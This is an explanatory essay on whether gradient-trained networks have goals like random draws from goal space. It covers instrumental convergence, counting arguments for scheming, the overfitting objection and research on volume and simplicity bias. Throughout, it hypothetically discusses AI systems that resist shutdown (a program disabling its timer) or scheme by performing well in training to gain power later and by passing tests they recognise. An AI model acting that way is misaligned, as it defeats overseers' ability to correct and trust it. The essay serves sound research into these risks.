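# Do the goals produced by gradient-based training resemble random draws from the space of possible goals?

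## Goals, training and claims about most goals

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rely on the claim that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to seek survival, money and computing hardware, because these help with almost any project. A very capable system might acquire them in ways that harm humanity. However, engineers create AI systems by training a neural network, repeatedly adjusting it to do better on examples they have chosen. Whatever goal the network ends up with is a product of that training, rather than something engineers picked from the space of possible goals. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much we can infer about the goals that training produces from a claim about most possible goals.

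In this debate, a system's goal is what its behaviour is organised to bring about. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a stricter definition, under which a system has a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The mathematical literature mostly models a goal as a function that assigns a number to each state of the world, with an agent that acts to maximise the total.

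### How developers train a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers usually set by gradient descent. The developer runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly it did. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w → w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient of the loss L, and η for the step size. The developer repeats this update a very large number of times, without anyone writing a goal into the network.

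The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the task as predicting what comes next in a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a web forum conversation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models see billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue a text in the manner of a wide range of writers and characters.

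Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material. A developer can train a model further on a large collection of radiological images so that it can read X-rays, or on examples of helpful answers so that it becomes a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so it modifies a network that has already learned a great deal.

In reinforcement learning, the network acts and then receives a score, called the training reward. The update makes actions that led to high scores more likely in similar situations and actions that led to low scores less likely. The score may come from human judgements of which answers are better, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. An agent's policy is the rule that takes it from situations to actions, and here the network is the policy.

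Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a network trained by reinforcement learning will not necessarily pursue reward, even though textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward signal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations got the trash into the can, such as those for recognising and grasping trash. If the robot has never acted on a thought about the button, no such thought has been strengthened. Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain spot, and the spot holds the only red object around, the agent earns the same score whether its goal is to get reward, reach the spot or reach red things.

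Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods and grants that a network could come to pursue reward. Turner predicts that it usually won't, but this prediction depends on a view of learning that Turner holds only weakly. Even if the prediction is wrong, the training reward and the learned goal are still distinct. This distinction is why there is a question about learned goals, since a developer who knows the reward exactly may still not know what the network pursues.

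### Useful, pursued, and pursued by a trained system

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the standard statement of the claim about goals in general, which is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom writes that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". One is self-preservation. An agent that still exists next year can act then to further its goal, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on existing. Bostrom's other examples are keeping its present goals, getting smarter, improving its technology and gaining resources. Later writers group most of these under power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different outcomes. The usual example is avoiding shutdown.

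The word "implying" in Bostrom's statement marks an inference from one claim to another, and two philosophers have separated those claims. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws nearly the same distinction. Answering the question about training requires a further distinction.

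Suppose an office assistant program shuts down at six every evening but could disable the timer if it tried. One claim is that running past six would help with most goals the program might have. This is easy to accept, because whether the program aims to sort invoices or compute digits of pi, it could do more with extra hours.

A stronger claim is that most programs with such goals would actually disable the timer. But tampering has drawbacks. It takes time away from the invoices, the staff may notice and replace the program, and it may damage something else the program cares about. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with many personal goals, yet most people sensibly don't try to become one. Thorstad would find money useful too but would not rob a bank for it, even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of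 law. A common reply is that a superintelligent agent would find such drawbacks trivial. Gallow's answer, which seems right as far as it goes, is that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small has already assumed something about what the agent wants.

Safety depends on whether the particular program this company has trained will disable the timer. Training it on particular texts and rewarding particular behaviour made some goals more likely than others. To predict whether it will tamper, we have to add up the probabilities that training gave to the goals that favour tampering. We can know that most goals favour tampering, and so that this sum has many terms, without knowing how large those terms are.

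### An urn with ten goals

Suppose an urn contains ten possible goals for the office program. Eight give the program a reason to stay switched on, such as sorting as many invoices as possible or computing as many digits of pi as possible. The two that don't are to finish today's list and stop, and to do as the operators ask, including about the timer. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that a program acts on its goal whenever it can, so the drawbacks just discussed don't apply.

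A measure over goals assigns a probability to each goal. A uniform measure assigns every goal the same probability, and a uniform draw picks a goal at random under that measure. The chance that a uniform draw gives a program that stays on is 8 in 10.

If training makes each of the two exceptions k times as likely as each of the eight, the chance of getting a program that stays on becomes 8/(8 + 2k). That is one half at k = 4, 20 per cent at k = 16, and just under 4 per cent at k = 100. Whatever the value of k, eight of the ten goals in the urn favour staying on, so it remains true that most of them do.

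Training can also make staying on more likely. If the company rewards the program for the number of invoices it gets through, the goal of sorting as many as possible may gain the most probability. If each of the eight goals that favour staying on becomes four times as likely as each of the other two, the chance of staying on rises to about 94 per cent. So showing only that training favours some goals over others removes the support for the 80 per cent figure, but does not show that the true figure is lower.

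The 80 per cent figure also depends on how someone wrote the list of goals. If we split "do as the operators ask" into twenty goals, one for each operator whose word might be final, a uniform draw picks a goal that favours staying on in 8 cases out of 29, even though the program in the office hasn't changed.

Real spaces of goals are infinite, so counting goals can't establish what most of them favour. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. "Most goals" therefore has no definite meaning without a measure over the space of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a natural uniform measure by drawing a value for each state of the world independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses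 weaker conditions, counting a goal as randomly generated if swapping values between outcomes never changes its probability, the measure rules out no region of the space, and complete indifference has probability zero.

Researchers disagree about how many goals would favour survival even if goals were drawn at random. Tarsney argues that a destroyed agent has only one prospect, while a surviving agent could presumably get that same prospect by doing nothing and has others too. Survival is then no worse and may be better, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. Gallow, using a somewhat different random draw, also finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, as well as biases towards keeping one's present desires and leaving less to chance. But Gallow denies that these add up to a general bias towards survival, resources or power. The two seem to disagree less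 about the mathematics than about how often one option in a real decision includes everything the other offers. Tarsney concedes that this is rare, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and concludes that convergence may predict rather little for agents without a good chance of near-absolute power.

### What a random draw leaves out

Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we have no grounds for favouring one outcome over another. Bostrom similarly uses convergence to predict what a superintelligent agent will do without detailed knowledge of its goals. He gives two other ways to predict such an agent, which apply when designers have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, or when it is a copy of a human mind and inherits human motives. Bostrom's companion thesis, that almost any level of intelligence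 could go with almost any goal, concerns which combinations are possible, not how probable they are.

People who train a network are not in this state of ignorance, because they know roughly what data it was trained on and what behavior was rewarded. Gallow says in passing that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the countless other desires it might have had. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside to see what follows if desires are random.

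Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give a small example of how far from uniform the probabilities can be. They started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with the goal of making paperclips. They find it very implausible that any of the later training encouraged this goal in particular, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the model was trained on such writing. If goals were drawn uniformly, making paperclips would be no more likely than making thumbtacks. The example is weak evidence about what the model pursues, because the prompt strongly suggested a villain, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model has any agency beyond the character it plays. It does suggest that a goal's probability depends much more on the text a network learned from than on any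 count of possible goals.

### The question and three answers

Whether a claim about most possible goals applies to trained systems depends on how likely gradient-based training is to produce each goal, and especially on the total probability of goals that favour gaining or keeping power. The claim carries over if training makes all goals nearly equally likely, or if it makes some likelier than others in ways unrelated to power. If training concentrates probability on goals that favour power, or on goals that do not, the claim can still be true of possible goals but predict very little about trained systems.

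One answer is that the proportion of possible goals that favour seeking power does predict how trained networks will behave. Bostrom assumes this when he writes "implying", and theorems by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents have given it mathematical support. Anyone who gives this answer needs a reason to treat a trained network's goal as a roughly random pick, at least with respect to whether it favours seeking power. The usual reason is that developers do not know how to control training precisely enough to produce one of the goals that don't.

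Thorstad replies that training makes the count of possible goals irrelevant. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he might do to her steeply increases the number of reshuffled value systems that favour crime, but it hardly changes the chance that he would have become a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and not from reshuffling outcomes. Likewise, he argues, an intelligent system with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning could still reliably come to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. His argument depends mostly on this comparison, which assumes that training steers a network's values about as dependably as a decent childhood steers a person's. That assumption has to be tested against evidence about training.

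A third group of writers gives the number of possible goals of each kind a smaller role. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that training strengthens whatever motivations produce rewarded behaviour, which counts heavily against many goals. Quite different motivations can still earn equally high reward: wanting the reward itself, wanting something far off and behaving well in training to get it, or having a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Which of these a system ends up with depends on other influences, including what pretraining left behind, which motivations are simpler for a network to represent, and how many goals of each kind there are. The last of these is best known from an argument that a trained system may be scheming, that is, behaving well in training in order to gain power for other ends later.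 A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the differences between these motivations matter because systems that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes once they are in use.

In the urn, this means training removes some balls and leaves others. Suppose four goals remain, all of which produce the same good behaviour every day until six o'clock, and three of them favour disabling the timer. Three out of four is still only a count, so finding the chance of getting one of those three requires a probability for each remaining goal, as it did with the original ten.

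## The counting argument and the overfitting objection

The best-known argument based on the number of goals that training doesn't rule out is about scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers AI systems capable enough to understand that they are being trained and what their trainers reward. To scheme, such a system has to care about what happens after the episode, Carlsmith's term for the period over which training pushes the system to do well. A system that wants something next year has a reason to score well in training now if it expects that to give it more influence then.

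### The strict and hazy versions

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. To score highly without scheming, it has to want gold coins, something that almost always comes with gold coins, or the reward itself. These are fairly specific goals, but a schemer could want as many paperclips as possible over all of time, or staples, or happiness, because each of these goals gives it the same reason to collect coins during training. So, in some sense, more of the high-scoring systems are schemers than non-schemers. According to the strict counting argument, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

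The counting argument assumes that scheming is a good plan for all those goals. Carlsmith doubts this, because training may keep changing a schemer's goal even while the schemer cooperates. He compares this to stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting your brain to make you stack better. You might end up caring more about bricks than about the charity.

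The strict argument is better than a count of all possible goals because it includes only goals that would earn high reward. But it still assumes that training is roughly equally likely to produce any of them. Carlsmith does not accept this assumption, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which of them training produces. For example, a schemer has to spend effort working out when to behave and looking for chances to defect. Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican one. If we don't know what Bob likes, we might divide the probability evenly between cuisines instead of between restaurants, though the number of restaurants still seems at least somewhat relevant.

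A very lopsided count can also be easier to overcome than it looks. Carlsmith gives a made-up example with 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But the halvings only help if something in training distinguishes schemers from non-schemers, which high reward alone does not do.

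The version Carlsmith finds persuasive is the hazy counting argument. Its premise is that, if scheming is a good plan, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up a schemer and still get high reward. He concludes that we should give substantial weight to the possibility that training selects a schemer, unless we have some further reason to think it won't. The number of goals matters here, but only loosely. For example, Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a system behaves well because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, since so few goals would lead to that behavior.

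He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, but it accounts for a good part of his belief in scheming. He considers a goal-directed system that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and comes out of standard training on varied, long real-world tasks. He gives about a 25 per cent probability that such a system would be performing well in substantial part to gain power. This estimate, which he says comes from his gut, also takes into account his reasons for doubting that systems will scheme.

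### A parody about memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, like a student who has memorised the answers to past exams. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function (an assignment of outputs to inputs), whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. So there are more ways to fit the training data and overfit than to fit it and generalise, and other things equal we should expect training to produce a network that overfits. Each step matches a step of the strict argument. The conclusion is false, although before the rise of deep learning many researchers expected a network with more adjustable numbers than training examples to overfit.

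Their worked example comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), in which Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do four-digit addition. In one set of runs, each network learned from 992 problems. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 possible pairs of numbers, and their sums range from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. A function gives one of these answers to every pair, so there are 19,999^(10^8) functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The training problems fix the answers to 992 pairs and leave the other 99,999,008 free, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get every training problem right.

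Suppose we drew one of those functions at random, giving each the same probability. It would have 1 chance in 19,999 of being right on any new pair, so on average it would get about 5,000 of the remaining hundred million or so right. Belrose and Pope report that the proportion of functions that get more than half the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000.

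More training data would not help. Even with fifty million training problems, a function drawn evenly from those that fit the data would still have 1 chance in 19,999 of getting each new problem right, because the answers to some pairs do not constrain the answers to others. Learning from examples is therefore impossible under an even measure over functions. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges sees the same mistake in how people use the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that any two optimization algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems. The theorems are correct, but the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems.

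Real networks learn from examples. Caballero and colleagues measured the loss on new addition problems, averaging over hundreds of runs with different random seeds. The loss began to fall more steeply once the training set reached about 415 problems. The networks were learning something about addition in general from a tiny fraction of the possible problems, and they learned more from larger training sets.

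Counting only the functions that networks can compute does not easily answer the overfitting objection, because networks can compute functions that overfit. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent. The bad networks often have weights close to those of the good ones, but gradient descent normally does not end up at them. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones, although a simple count would lead us to expect the opposite.

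### What should the count be even over?

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. They point out that the rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect to see dice balanced at every tilt, but they almost never stop on a corner.

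The answer also depends on how we divide up the outcomes, as it did when we split one goal in the urn into twenty. Teaching notes from the University of Pittsburgh, *HPS 0628 Paradox*, illustrate this with colours. If a thing of unknown colour is either red or not red, the principle gives red a probability of 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. These add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

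Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible doesn't solve this, because a continuous quantity has no finest division. The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the standard example. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

We could choose the chord's two endpoints at random. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord, the chord is longer than a side exactly when its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.

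We could instead choose how far the chord lies from the centre. In a circle of radius r, each side of the triangle is r/2 from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer. A distance drawn uniformly between 0 and r is less than r/2 half the time, so the probability that the chord is longer than a side is 1/2.

Or we could choose the chord's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. The midpoint has to fall within r/2 of the centre. That region has an area of π(r/2)², a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

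Each of these draws is even, but over a different quantity. If we draw distances evenly, half the midpoints land in the inner disc and half in the ring around it, although the ring has three times the area. Marinoff concludes in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* that Bertrand posed the question too vaguely. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to defend indifference by appealing to symmetry. *What makes a probability question well defined part II* explains that the question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes required an answer that stays the same when we change them. This gave him an answer of 1/2, though philosophers still dispute whether the requirement is justified.

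As with the chord, we can describe a trained network in several ways: by its goal, by the function it computes or by its weights. A distribution that is uniform over one of these is generally not uniform over the others. Tarsney's condition on random goals is a symmetry requirement much like Jaynes's. Under it, swapping values between outcomes never changes a goal's probability. Developers break that symmetry when they reward a system for gold coins but not for thumbtacks.

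An online discussion in May 2026 showed how far the comparison with chords extends. One side held that "random" has no meaning until we specify the process that draws the goals, so we should study training rather than the space of goals. A critic answered that even if nobody knows the right way to divide up the space, almost any sensible division would give human-friendly goals a tiny share. The first side replied that this claim counts ways of dividing the space, so it needs a measure over those ways. The critic then proposed choosing the weights of an enormous transformer at random, and argued that very few of the settings that made it superintelligent would also make it friendly. That may be true, but evolution often produces legs even though very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs.

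The critic's stronger point was that you still need a probability to make decisions, even if you reject the counting argument. Suppose you were offered a bet that wins you a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and loses you one cent if it doesn't, and you would be around to settle it either way. You would probably take the bet, which means you treat some probabilities as reasonable and others as not.

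### Counting weights

Turner, who helped prove the theorems about power-seeking in optimal agents, now jokes about being an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner's 2024 memo, grew out of a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay but makes a different objection, that both counting arguments wrongly count functions. Gradient descent adjusts weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function, so a sound argument would have to compare the volume of weight settings that lead to scheming with the volume of those that do not. Turner thinks this is much harder than counting functions, and that anyone who could do it for future networks could probably make a basic contribution to the theory of deep learning.

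Until someone does, Turner argues that counting gives almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning on human feedback will produce a schemer. Turner does not claim that scheming is impossible, and excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate is for training on long real-world tasks, so the two are partly discussing different systems.

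One reply to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is that the people best known for counting arguments, such as Evan Hubinger, do not endorse counting functions. Hubinger and Steven Byrnes have defended counts that give simpler possibilities more weight, which do not imply that networks overfit.

### Does the failure carry over to scheming?

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason as the strict one. There seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so by the same reasoning we should have given overfitting substantial weight too. Carlsmith had described the hazy argument as mostly a move towards agnosticism about what training prefers. He accepts that it has this implication, but replies that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had the evidence.

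He returned to Bob, who is now in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should think it quite likely that Bob ate Chinese food for dinner. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about his outing, but it isn't clear that this should change our guess about dinner much. We would have more reason to change it if we had seen Bob seek out a Mexican restaurant among many Chinese ones in another city.

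Overfitting counts as evidence about scheming only if whatever makes networks generalise also works against schemers. Carlsmith asked what that could be. A preference for systems that behave the same way on new examples as in training wouldn't work against schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both cases. A preference for simple functions might explain why networks generalise, but people disagree about whether it favours schemers.

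Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. Testing a network on new sums shows whether it has only memorised the old ones, so researchers could keep only the training methods that generalised. But a schemer that recognises a test has a reason to pass it, so the good test scores that refute the overfitting argument are much weaker evidence against scheming.

The parody refutes an even count over functions. It also leaves the strict argument without support, because nobody has shown why an even count should work for goals when it fails so badly for functions. A defender could reply that indifference applies only to goals, because a goal is more basic than the behaviour it causes, but Belrose and Pope deny that networks have goals of this kind. These arguments do not establish which goals training favours.

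Rejecting the counting argument also doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's own estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance or less of arising spontaneously. Someone who gives up an argument for scheming should return to the probability they would have assigned without it, which could be well above one in a thousand if they don't know what training favours. Lowering it to Belrose and Pope's figure requires positive evidence about training. They sketch some, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to switch from cooperation to betrayal on a subtle cue. Carlsmith agrees that if training does work against schemers, this could quickly outweigh any advantage they have in number.

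## How training favours some functions over others

Turner's objection to both counting arguments was that gradient descent adjusts weights, so a sound argument would have to compare volumes of weight settings. Researchers have made such comparisons for small networks, though for functions rather than goals. They find that some functions take up a vastly larger volume of weight settings than others, and that these functions tend to be simple. It is less clear whether gradient descent produces each function with a probability proportional to its volume.

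### From weights to functions

Suppose a network consists of a single unit with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if ax + by + c is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. Let each of the weights a, b and c be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 settings. There are four possible input pairs, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible functions from inputs to outputs.

Twelve of the 27 settings always output 0, and another four always output 1. The other eleven each compute a different function, such as "x and y" or "x or y". This network cannot compute the remaining three of the 16 possible functions. An even draw over functions gives "always 0" a probability of 1/16, or about 6 per cent, but an even draw over weights gives it 12/27, or 44 per cent. The second figure is higher because "always 0" puts few constraints on the weights. When c is −1, for example, eight of the nine combinations of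 a and b produce it.

Now suppose the training data consist of two examples, (x = 0, y = 0) and (x = 1, y = 0), both with the answer 0. Four of the 16 functions fit, so an even draw over those four gives each a 25 per cent chance. But 15 weight settings fit, and 12 of them compute "always 0", so a random draw from those settings gives "always 0" 80 per cent of the time. That helps only if "always 0" is correct. If the correct function is "output y", the draw over weights has a 1 in 15 chance of giving it, compared with 1 in 4 for the even draw over functions.

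Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied the same effect in a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The parameter–function map in the title is the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two layers of 40 units. Seven such inputs can take 2^7 = 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network could compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and recorded which function the network computed with each one.

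Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to the frequencies implies that the most common function appears about once in 90 draws, and that the most common and rarest functions differ in probability by a factor of about 10^39. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. This fits a theoretical bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The theory implies that any function a network strongly favours must be simple, but it does not prove that a network favours some functions over others.

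A bias towards simple functions can be too weak to make a network generalise, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that ordinary networks generalise because the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which offsets this growth so that no level of complexity dominates.

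They tested this on the same 128 inputs by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, which weakened the preference for simple functions. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse, although they still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. As with the urn, a large enough number of alternatives can outweigh even an enormous preference.

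### The volume hypothesis

Real networks have continuous weights, so researchers measure volume instead of counting settings. They usually define a region's volume as the probability that randomly drawn weights fall inside it, often using the same distribution that developers draw starting weights from. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the volume that fits the training data belongs to networks that also do well on new data, so almost any reasonable way of fitting the data will find such a network. If that is right, a counting argument over weights could work even though one over functions fails.

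Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong form of the claim that training resembles random sampling from a weaker one. In the strong form, training draws weights from a Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at weights w is proportional to ρ(w)e^(−L(w)), where ρ(w) is the density of the starting distribution at w and L(w) is the loss. Among weights that fit equally well, a function's chance then depends only on how much of the starting distribution falls on weights that compute it. All the bias toward simple functions comes from the network's architecture, and gradient descent finds low loss without adding any bias.

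Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent moves fastest in the directions where the loss is steepest, so the weights bunch up within a valley of low loss, contrary to the formula. They find a second form, the basin volume hypothesis, more realistic. It applies only between valleys. If two valleys fit the data and one has three times the volume of the other, training should end up in the larger one three times as often, regardless of where in the valley it stops.

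The basin form of the hypothesis would be close to true by definition if a valley's volume included every starting point from which training flows into it. It becomes a real prediction when researchers measure the valley's volume separately, for example as the volume of low-loss weights around a finished network.

### Random sampling against gradient descent

Some of the best early evidence for the strong form came from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few training examples at a time. In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd numbers from even ones, then recorded how it labelled 100 new images, which can be labelled in 2^100 (about 10^30) ways. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts and counted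 how often each labelling came up. They then estimated how often each would come up if they drew weights at random and kept only those that fit the training data.

The two sets of probabilities mostly agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. On average, SGD got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong and random sampling got 1.61 per cent wrong. However, drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Critics doubt that the approximation holds for practical networks.

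Guess and Check avoids the approximation by drawing random weights until a network gets every training example right. It is practical only for very small training sets, since random guesses would get all 16 two-way labels right once in 65,536 tries, and all 32 once in about four billion. Chiang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, reported that the networks it found generalised about as well as those found by SGD.

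Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They trained 2,000 networks to tell 0s from 7s using 16 images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and Guess and Check 82.8 per cent. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network classified every training image correctly, which left SGD with almost no gradient to follow, so it stopped improving. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

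Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks to separate the effects of SGD from those of the architecture. Making networks wider improved SGD's results but left Guess and Check's mostly unchanged, so they credit that gain to SGD. Adding layers generally made Guess and Check worse and made SGD worse or no better, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. Running SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found nearly always improved them, even though they already fit the training data perfectly. At least with so few examples, SGD is doing more than selecting a typical network that fits.

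*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network that reconstructs a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements. As the model gets wider, Guess and Check gets worse until it does no better than ignoring the data, whereas earlier proofs show that gradient descent generalises well. The paper also proves that, in the version without nonlinear steps, adding layers improves Guess and Check until it generalises perfectly. Peleg and Hein saw the opposite in their small image networks, so neither result about depth looks like a general rule.

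The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied larger training sets by using networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, with about 76,000 weights in the basic version. Their method takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many settings produce each combination, even when some combinations are many orders of magnitude rarer than others.

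With 30 training images of the ten digits, a typical network that fit them all classified 28.5 per cent of new images correctly, while one trained by gradient descent classified 58.7 per cent correctly. With 300 images the figures were 66.6 and 83.2, and with 600 they were 75.0 and 88.5, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 13.5. It also narrowed in most of Pakman and colleagues' other comparisons, though it never closed. They conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) is consistent with this, as it gives an upper bound on how many examples random networks that fit the data need before they generalise. It seems plausible that the trend continues, but 600 images is far less data than a language model is trained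 on.

### Networks that fit the data and fail

Belrose and Pope challenge the counting argument by citing deliberately bad networks, which later papers call "poisoned". These networks come from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019). An ordinary network and a poisoned one both got every training photograph of house numbers right, but on new photographs the ordinary one scored 97.1 per cent and the poisoned one 28.2 per cent.

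In a simpler task, Huang and colleagues found bad solutions near every point they checked along the path of ordinary training. Training still missed them, which they attribute to the good solutions occupying far more volume. They measured how far they could move from each finished network in random directions before the loss rose above a cutoff. The regions around the good networks were only somewhat wider, but the difference multiplies across all the weights. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region that is 10 per cent wider in every direction has more than 10^11,000 times the volume. For the house numbers, they estimated that the good regions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the bad ones.

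But good solutions do not always have the most volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) found that poisoned networks typically occupied smaller regions on two other image tasks as well. The paper also examined networks trained on far more correct data. A network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a possible solution for training on those 60 alone. It classifies 97.7 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent for a network trained on only the 60. Yet when volume was measured using only the 60 examples, the better network occupied the smaller region. Adding data shrank the regions around the worse solutions until the region around the better one was the largest.

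Volume may therefore help predict what training will find, but the largest region need not contain what the developer wanted. With too little data, the best available solution can occupy a tiny share of the volume that fits the data. The goal a developer wants could be just as hard to find if the training examples don't distinguish it well from other goals.

### Language models

Scherlis and Belrose extended these measurements to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They moved from the trained weights in random directions until the model's predictions had changed by more than a small fixed amount, which marked the edge of a region of similar behaviour. They estimate that randomly drawn starting weights would land in this region about once in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) tries, which is 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This is not the chance that training produces a model that behaves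 like Pythia, because many other regions might also contain such models.

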